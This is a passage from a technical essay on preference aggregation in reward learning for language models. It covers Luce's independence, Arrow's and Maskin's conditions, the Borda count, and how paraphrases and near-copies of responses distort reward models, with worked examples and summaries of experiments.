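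Xu and colleagues also examine inclusive learning, a method intended to make a model's answers reflect the diversity of people's preferences. It uses the logarithm of the model's own probability for each response as that response's score, and it can fail even with pairs. If 60% of people prefer the majority's category, training makes each response in that category 1.5 times as likely as each response in the other. Suppose there are 10 responses in the majority's category and n in the minority's. The majority's category then gets a total probability of

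(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + n) = 15 / (15 + n).

This is 60% when n is 10, as intended, but about 13% when n is 100 and 1.5% when n is 1,000. The minority's view wins because there are more ways to express it. Xu and colleagues suggest this would favour long answers, since there are many more ways to write a thousand words than ten. They prove that sequence likelihood calibration, a related method, has the same weakness.

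Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem because its policy formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If we divide a response's starting probability among a hundred paraphrases with the same reward, their total probability after training is the same as the single response would have had.

### The experiment with PaLM 2

To test the effect on a real reward model, Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and collected answers from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 usually gave more information. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. In one set, every query had one answer from each model. In the other, every query had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

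GPT-4 also served as the annotators. The researchers instructed it to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and it chose an answer written by GPT-4 in about 70% of queries, whether there were two answers or four. The researchers then trained reward models based on a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Answers per training query | Accuracy on test pairs | Answer with the higher score |
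| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | About 70% | Almost always GPT-4's |
| Four | Below 50% | Usually GPT-3.5's |

The best possible accuracy is about 70%, since 30% of the simulated annotators wanted the other kind of answer. With four answers, the reward model was less accurate than a coin toss.

The numbers fit the theory. If all four answers had equal scores, Luce's formula would predict that GPT-4's three answers get 75% of the choices. They got about 70%, so each of them must score lower than the single answer from GPT-3.5. The same reasoning implies that a majority of 80% would have produced the right order, so the error depends on a fairly close contest. (The paper's own explanation has a slip. It considers an annotator who chooses a concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5, and states that under Luce's independence this would rise to 2/3 with three informative answers.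 It would actually fall to 2/11.)

The experiment is good evidence that a neural network can make this mistake, but weaker evidence of how often networks do. The annotators were simulated, and their instructions created the two types that the theory assumes. Xu and colleagues report results for one prompt, though they say others gave similar results. They acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common form of RLHF, which fits a reward model to pairwise comparisons.

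### Using larger menus safely

Larger menus are useful because an annotator who reads four responses can provide more information than one who reads two. Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a larger menu into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws.

One flaw appears in the paper's example with shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. If a developer counts each annotator's favourite as beating the other two responses on the menu, the minority's response beats each of the others 40 times for every 30 times it loses, so it still gets the highest score. The conversion works if annotators rank all three responses, because 60% of the rankings place each of the majority's responses above the minority's.

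With complete rankings, a developer could also use the Plackett–Luce model, which applies Luce's formula to the choice of first place, then to the choice of second place from the remaining responses, and so on. This also gives the right order in the example. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which breaking rankings into pairs performed better in practice than fitting Plackett–Luce to the same rankings. Researchers still build new methods on Plackett–Luce, such as the one in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026).

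*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) offers developers a choice between Luce's formula and a version of the Mallows model, which treats people's rankings as noisy copies of one central ranking. Neither naturally describes a population with two opposed types of people. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) focuses on the responses instead and looks for methods that near-identical responses cannot distort.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) replaces Luce's independence with a model in which a random person's values for the responses follow a joint normal distribution. These values can be correlated, so the model can represent the fact that people who like "cat" also like "feline".

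They prove that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations. For example, if all responses are equally good on average, every pair splits evenly, whatever the correlations are. The pairs formed from "dog", "cat" and "feline" all split evenly, just as they would if the three words were unrelated. Training on pairs therefore avoids Xu and colleagues' failure, but it doesn't teach the reward model that "cat" and "feline" are synonyms.

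Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of choices from menus of three do determine all the averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. They also give an efficient way to estimate these averages and correlations, and report better personalisation on several real datasets. Their guarantees are for a fixed list of n items, and the number of different triples the method needs grows roughly as n². A language model has far too many possible responses for this to work without further assumptions about how the responses are related.

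### Evidence from votes on chatbots

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested Luce's assumption on about 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They looked for a pattern suggested by the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 criticism of Luce. Debreu imagined a choice that included two recordings of the same piece of music. Someone comparing the two recordings can concentrate on the few details that differ, so the better one should win more reliably than their overall scores imply.

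The votes showed this pattern. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct contests that did not end in a tie, but their results against the same other models implied only 60.3%. To measure the effect in general, Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much larger the log-odds between related models were than the Bradley–Terry model predicts, relative to unrelated models:

| Relationship between the two models | Log-odds compared with the prediction |
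| --- | --- |
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 times |
| Different sizes from the same generation | 1.26 times |
| Different generations from the same company | 1.12 times |

A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The single score is therefore wrong in a predictable way, but the error matters less for ranking all the models than for judging how much better a new version is.

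Bakshi and colleagues also tested Luce's independence directly, using menus of three answers. When they pooled choices over many prompts, adding a near-copy of a model took votes mostly from the original, as "feline" does from "cat". The effect was small, shifting the log-odds by 0.10, whereas adding "feline" shifts the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by 0.69. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the judges were language models, so this does not test how humans choose from larger menus.

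The effect was even smaller within a single prompt, and clear for only two of the four judges. Part of the pooled effect may arise because related models do well and badly on the same prompts. The within-prompt result matters for RLHF because a reward model scores answers to one prompt at a time. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that their findings extend to reward models.

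## Whether a training signal should satisfy independence

Reward learning violates Arrow's independence condition. This is a defect only if the group's ranking of two responses should ignore what people think of every other response. By Arrow's theorem, a rule that always meets independence, respects unanimity and has no dictator will sometimes fail to produce a ranking. A developer who insisted on independence would therefore have to train on something like raw majority preferences, including any cycles in them.

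### What independence would protect

The usual argument for independence comes from elections. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries in the United States:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Plurality rule counts only first places, so Trump wins with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. Rubio is a spoiler because he takes first places away from Kasich. If the 25% who rank Rubio first moved him to the bottom, Kasich would win by 60% to 40%. No voter would have changed their mind about Kasich and Trump, so a rule that satisfies Arrow's independence condition must rank those two the same way in both cases.

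Training has this problem when annotators pick a favourite from more than two responses, as in Xu and colleagues' example of "cat" and "feline". Pairwise comparisons are less vulnerable, because a response that a rival replaces as some annotators' favourite can still win its comparisons with other responses.

Another argument for independence is specific to training, where responses other than A and B are in the data only because a model happened to write them. Under independence, a developer could rank A against B using only comparisons of those two, and a different batch of samples would not change the result. Under the Borda count, the result depends on the batch, as the earlier example with short and long answers showed.

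Independence would also leave less room for manipulation. Of the five people who ranked colours, two rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green, so red wins with 7 Borda points to blue's 6. If the three blue supporters instead report blue, green, red, then red drops to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Their only lie is about the order of red and green. Paid annotators seldom have a reason to do this, but users who rate a chatbot's answers on a political question might. Someone who can add near-copies of a response to the data may not need to lie, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* mentions such manipulation as one reason to guard against duplicates.

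Each of these arguments identifies a bad way for a third response to affect the comparison between A and B, but none shows that every such effect is bad.

### Evidence of how strongly people prefer something

Maskin argues that Arrow's independence is too strict because it discards evidence about the strength of people's preferences. His example has two profiles, shown here for 100 people with the Borda points used so far:

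| | 45 people | 55 people | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First profile | A, C, B | B, A, C | 145 | 110 | 45 |
| Second profile | A, B, C | B, A, C | 145 | 155 | 0 |

A is ahead of B in the first profile and behind in the second, although nobody has changed how they rank the two. Arrow's independence condition forbids this. But C is nobody's favourite in either profile, so it does not split the first-place votes. In the first profile, 45 people think B is so much worse than A that C fits in between, and Maskin considers this a reason to give their preference for A more weight.

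The argument assumes exchangeability. An observer knows a person's three utilities but not which alternative has which, so every assignment is equally likely. Suppose the utilities are 10, 7 and 0. If C ranks between A and B, then A and B have the utilities 10 and 0, and the gap between them is 10. If C is last, the gap is 3, and if C is first, it is 7, so the gap averages 5 when C is not in between.

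The same calculation works for any three numbers, because the largest gap is always the sum of the two smaller ones. With three alternatives, ranking C between A and B therefore indicates a preference between them that is twice as strong, on average, as when C is ranked above or below both. Maskin's argument requires only that the preference be stronger, which he says is all the observer can conclude about strength without knowing more about the utilities.

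Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. The group ranking of A and B must stay the same between two profiles if each person

- ranks A and B in the same order in both, and
- has the same number of other alternatives between A and B in both.

The modified condition adds the second requirement. In the example, C is no longer between A and B in 45 rankings, so the modified condition allows the group's ranking of A and B to change. In the primary, Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump, whether the 25% put him first or last. The modified condition therefore still requires the group's ranking of Kasich and Trump to stay the same, which rules out plurality.

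Maskin concludes that his condition prevents spoilers, but this relies on a narrow definition of "spoiler". By his definition, C is a spoiler for B if B loses its lead over A when some voters move C from the bottom of their ranking to the top. In the table above, B also loses its lead when C moves only from the bottom to the middle. B would beat A by 55 to 45 if they were the only options, so B's supporters could fairly call C a spoiler here too.

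### Which rules Maskin's condition leaves

Maskin proves that only the Borda count meets the modified condition together with several milder ones. The rule must accept every profile of strict rankings and treat all people alike and all alternatives alike. Moving an alternative up in people's rankings must never hurt it, and must break a tie in its favour. The result must depend continuously on the share of people who hold each ranking. The last condition, which Maskin calls ranking consistency, is that if separate groups each arrive at the same strict ranking, its top alternative must also come top when the groups are combined. The proof assumes infinitely many people, so that exact ties can always occur.

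To see where the Borda count comes from, suppose a special case in which everyone holds one of the three rankings in a Condorcet cycle: ABC, BCA or CAB.

1. If a third of people hold each ranking, A and B must tie. If the rule put A above B, then treating all alternatives alike would force it to put B above C and C above A as well, which is not a ranking.
2. People who rank ABC or CAB put A one place above B. People who rank BCA put B two places above A. By Maskin's condition, only the sizes of these two camps matter, so A and B tie whenever exactly two-thirds of people prefer A.
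3. If more than two-thirds prefer A, it must come out above B. If fewer do, B must come out above A.

This is the Borda count, in which one person ranking B two places above A balances two people ranking A one place above B. On these three rankings, the Borda count even meets Arrow's original condition, because knowing whether someone prefers A to B also tells us how many places apart they ranked them.

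For general profiles, the proof combines special cases like this one, and that step needs ranking consistency. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, shows what can happen without it. One of his rules for three alternatives divides people into those whose ranking belongs to the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB and those whose ranking belongs to the reverse cycle. It works out A's Borda lead over B within each group, multiplies the lead by 2 plus the group's share of the population, and adds the two results. Gendler gives an example with 31 people:

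| People | Cycle | Position of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | First | One place above B |
| 8 | First | Two places below B |
| 4 | Second | One place below B |

By the Borda count, A's lead is 19 − 16 − 4 = −1, so B wins. Under Gendler's rule, the first group's lead of 3 is multiplied by about 2.87 and the second group's lead of −4 by about 2.13, which makes the total slightly positive, so A wins. The rule meets Maskin's other conditions, but it gives people more influence for belonging to the larger cycle, which is hard to justify. Gendler calls such combinations "pathological".

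The exception is also of little use for language models, because almost every prompt has more than three possible responses. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024), Gendler proves that with at least four alternatives and a finite number of people, Maskin's condition and equal treatment of people and alternatives leave only three rules. These are the Borda count, the Borda count in reverse, and a rule that always declares a complete tie. Adding the Pareto condition leaves only the ordinary Borda count. (With infinitely many people, the proof also needs a technical condition called measurability, which Pareto implies.)

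Under ideal assumptions, reward learning ranks responses by their Borda counts, and the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies Maskin's condition, Pareto and equal treatment. This is a strong defence of reward learning for a developer who accepts all three, but it depends on the claim behind Maskin's condition, that the number of responses ranked between two others is useful information.

### Sampled responses as a measure of strength

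Maskin defends exchangeability by arguing that a society usually adopts a rule before it knows which alternatives the rule will have to rank. This argument suits training unusually well when a developer draws responses independently from one model, because nothing distinguishes the responses until somebody reads them. Exchangeability can therefore be realistic even if A turns out to be a refusal and B an essay.

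With many samples, the number of responses between A and B reflects how much of the model's output a person ranks between them, rather than how strongly the person prefers A to B. Suppose someone values A at 1, B at 0.98 and D at 0. The model writes 90 other responses worth about 0.99 to this person and 10 worth about 0.5. A is then 91 places above B, while B is only 11 places above D. The Borda count therefore gives the preference for A over B about eight times as much weight as the preference for B over D, although the difference in value between B and D is 49 times as large for this person.

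If the 90 responses are versions of the same answer, the large gap reflects what the model tends to generate. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that the number of variants of an answer reflects how developers sample and filter responses as much as what people prefer. So ranking gaps are evidence of how strong a preference is when the samples are varied, but poor evidence when the model repeats itself.

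Maskin's inference also concerns only how strong a person's preference is relative to that same person's other preferences. The Borda count compares strength between people too, since one person who puts A two places above B cancels out two people who put B one place above A. Maskin acknowledges this, and observes that none of his conditions refers to such comparisons, which follow only from imposing all the conditions together. Under the Borda count, someone with little interest in a medical answer has as much influence as someone whose treatment depends on it.

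Developers could instead ask people to rate responses. If one person's points mean the same as another's, averaging the ratings reflects how strongly people prefer each response and also satisfies a version of independence, as in Dai and Fleisig's restatement. Strength of preference is therefore an argument against applying independence to rankings, but not against applying it to comparable ratings.

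Maskin doubts that we can obtain such ratings. We can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering a choice, but no similar test exists for how strongly they prefer it. Choices between lotteries come closest, but they also reflect attitudes to risk. People also have an incentive to exaggerate, even with just two alternatives. Exaggeration is a smaller worry with paid annotators than with voters, but we still have no test for how strongly annotators prefer a response, and one annotator's 7 may be another's 4. Annotators may also rate a response by comparing it with others they have just read, which would make its rating depend on those responses.

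Halpern and colleagues mention the time an annotator takes to decide as another source of information. A quick choice between A and B may indicate a strong preference, and this evidence does not involve a third response.

Comparisons with other responses can still help. Win rates between two responses do not determine people's average scores, as the earlier example with three annotators showed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that the resulting error has no upper limit when there are only two responses, but notes that earlier results on recovering separate groups of annotators from comparisons need enough alternatives. This supports Maskin's general view that third alternatives carry information about strength of preference, but it does not support extracting that information by counting places.

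### Rules and estimators

Annotators never judge most pairs of responses, so a learning algorithm that could use only comparisons of A with C to decide between A and C would usually have no data. This is not a decisive objection to independence, because it conflates two different things.

An aggregation rule takes everyone's complete preferences and returns a collective result. An estimator uses a limited sample of judgements to infer something about the population, such as the share of people who prefer A to C. Arrow's independence condition compares a rule's results for two complete preference profiles, so it constrains the rule but not the evidence an estimator may use to infer people's preferences.

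An estimator can be far more accurate if it also uses comparisons of other pairs. Suppose a developer has 10 comparisons of A with C, 1,000 of A with B and 1,000 of B with C, all of them close to even. The 10 direct comparisons give the log-odds of A against C with a standard error of about 0.63. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, adding the log-odds from the other two pairs estimates the same quantity with a standard error of about 0.09. A developer should not give up this sevenfold gain in precision to satisfy Arrow's independence condition, and the condition does not require it.

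We can test whether a method's rule violates independence by considering what happens as the number of comparisons for every pair grows. The preference model in Nash learning predicts the outcome of each pair separately. It relies on similar pairs when data are scarce. With more data, if the network is flexible enough, its prediction for A and C approaches the true share of people who prefer A to C, and the influence of other pairs fades.

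With a Bradley–Terry fit, this influence can be permanent. In the three-person Condorcet cycle, two of the three people prefer C to A, but the fitted scores give A and C an even chance against each other, however much data the developer collects.

How much independence matters depends on why annotators disagree. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard methods treat conflicting judgements as noisy observations of a shared truth. That is reasonable when annotators are judging which of two summaries contains fewer mistakes, and training is then purely an estimation problem. But when annotators disagree because they want different things, fitting the scores also determines whose wishes prevail, and Arrow's conditions apply to that choice.

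*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* points out that a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. Nearly everything a reward model learns about how that response compares with the others then comes from other pairs. So if new data about B reverse the order of A and C in real training, the developer may not be able to tell whether the estimate has improved or the rule has allowed an irrelevant alternative to affect the order.

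### Paraphrases and near-copies

Some of the appeal of independence may come from a weaker demand, that adding a second wording of the same answer should not change the result. Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition of this kind for elections in 1987. Candidates form a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a candidate outside the set wins, or whether the winner comes from the set.

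*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* adapts this to reward learning. There, an exact clone is a response with the same numerical features as an existing one, so every annotator values the two equally. Adding a clone should leave all existing rewards unchanged and give the clone the same reward as the original. Developers can achieve this by merging the data for identical responses. Near-clones are harder to handle, and language models produce many of them because their answers tend to cluster around a few ideas.

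The paper requires that adding a near-copy of a response change rewards only slightly. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than δ, and the rewards of the two near-copies differ by at most δ. This requirement applies only if the data match the population's true win rates. With limited data, comparisons involving a second wording can provide useful new information.

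Standard reward learning fails even with an exact copy. The paper's example has three groups of annotators who score responses A, B and C differently. A beats B in 64% of comparisons, B beats C in 64% and C beats A in 55%. Adding up each response's win rates, with half a win against itself, gives these Borda counts:

| | A | B | C | Copy of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the copy | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 | – |
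| With the copy | 2.04 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

B overtakes A because the copy of C adds another opponent that B usually beats and A usually loses to, even though the copy adds no new information about anyone's preferences.

The paper's solution is to give each response y a weight w(y) that measures how distinctive it is. We can picture all possible responses as points in a space, where similar texts are close together. The weight of a sampled response is the share of this space that is closer to it than to any other sampled response. The weighted loss is the sum, over all ordered pairs of responses y and z, of

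w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

plus a small penalty on large rewards. Without the weights, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for data in which every pair appears equally often. The weighted version ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, with each opponent counted according to its weight.

In the example, suppose A, B and C each have a weight of one third. If an exact copy of C is added and C splits its weight equally with it, C and its copy each have a weight of one sixth. The weighted win rates of A, B and C stay at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, so A remains first.

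Adding a near-copy of a response slightly changes the pair's combined weight and the weights of the other responses. In the paper's example, the sampled responses are three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1) reduces the weight of (1, 1) to 0.025, and the new response gets about 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not much more than (1, 1) had alone. The weights of (0, 0) and (1, 0) fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

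The paper proves that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two responses. This assumption is hard to satisfy for text. Changing a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg barely alters a medical answer's wording, and if the distance between the two versions is small, the method would treat a dangerous error as a near-copy. The distance between a sentence and its translation might also be large, in which case the method would count them as separate answers. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to detect duplicates, but must specify when two responses count as close.

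Using the weighted loss also requires choosing which space of responses to measure. The loss approximates an ordinary fit to data that include every response in that space, using the nearest sampled response in place of each missing one. In effect, it replaces the distribution of responses that the model writes with an even spread over the space. A strange response far from all the others then gets a large weight, because it is the nearest sampled response for a large part of the space.

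If the goal is to judge whether a response improves on what the model would otherwise write, a common answer and its paraphrases should count for more than a rare answer. An even spread is therefore not always the better standard.

To test the method, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained reward models on two datasets, one of which contained extra near-copies. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest with the near-copies added. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. The experiment shows that near-copies can change what a neural network learns to reward, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The researchers doubt that ordinary answers to such a prompt would fall into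 categories this distinct.

Maximal lotteries are unaffected by exact clones, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can change them, however close the copies are. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer B to A, so the maximal lottery always chooses B. A developer then adds a slightly reworded version of A. If 50.1% prefer the new version to B and a majority prefer it to A, the lottery always chooses the new version, so a tiny edit has moved all the probability from B to a near-copy of A. This can happen when the contest is close because a majority of 50.1% counts the same as one of 90%.

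### Three conditions applied to one example

We can compare Arrow's independence, Maskin's condition and Tideman's independence of clones on Maskin's example. We start from the second profile, where 45 people rank A, B, C and 55 rank B, A, C, so B leads A. The table shows three changes and whether each condition would let A overtake B. In the last row, C is not available until the developer adds it. Arrow's and Maskin's conditions assume a fixed set of alternatives, so for them we treat C as present from the start but last in everyone's ranking until it is added.

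| Change | Result under the Borda count | Arrow | Maskin | Clones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 45 people come to prefer C, a different answer, to B | A overtakes B | Not allowed | Allowed | Does not apply |
| 20 of the 55 people come to rank C, B, A | B stays ahead | Not allowed | Not allowed | Does not apply |
| The developer adds C, a paraphrase that everyone ranks just below A | A overtakes B | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

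The second change is a case of vote-splitting. Plurality rule would put A first, with 45 first-place votes against 35 for B and 20 for C. Maskin's condition rules out vote-splitting, as Arrow's does.

The first and third changes lead to the same rankings, with 45 people ranking A, C, B and 55 ranking B, A, C. C's position may be evidence that the 45 feel strongly if C is a different answer. But if C is a paraphrase of A, its position isn't evidence of anything, and A wins only because the developer included it twice. A rule that takes only rankings as input must give the same result in both cases, so responding to strength in one and ignoring the paraphrase in the other requires some information about the responses themselves. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that most research connecting alignment with social choice leaves this information out and treats alternatives as unstructured.

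Win rates sometimes provide the missing information. If annotators can barely tell A from C, they will choose each about half the time. B then wins 55% of its comparisons with both and keeps the highest Borda count. But if all 100 people reliably notice that C is slightly worse, A wins every comparison with C, just as it would if C were a completely different answer.

Even the weighted loss fails in that case. If B has a weight of one half, and A and C have a quarter each, the weighted win rates are 0.60 for A and 0.525 for B, so A still comes first. The guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that annotators choose almost evenly between nearly identical responses. To put B first, the developer would have to recognise that A and C are the same answer and merge them before counting.
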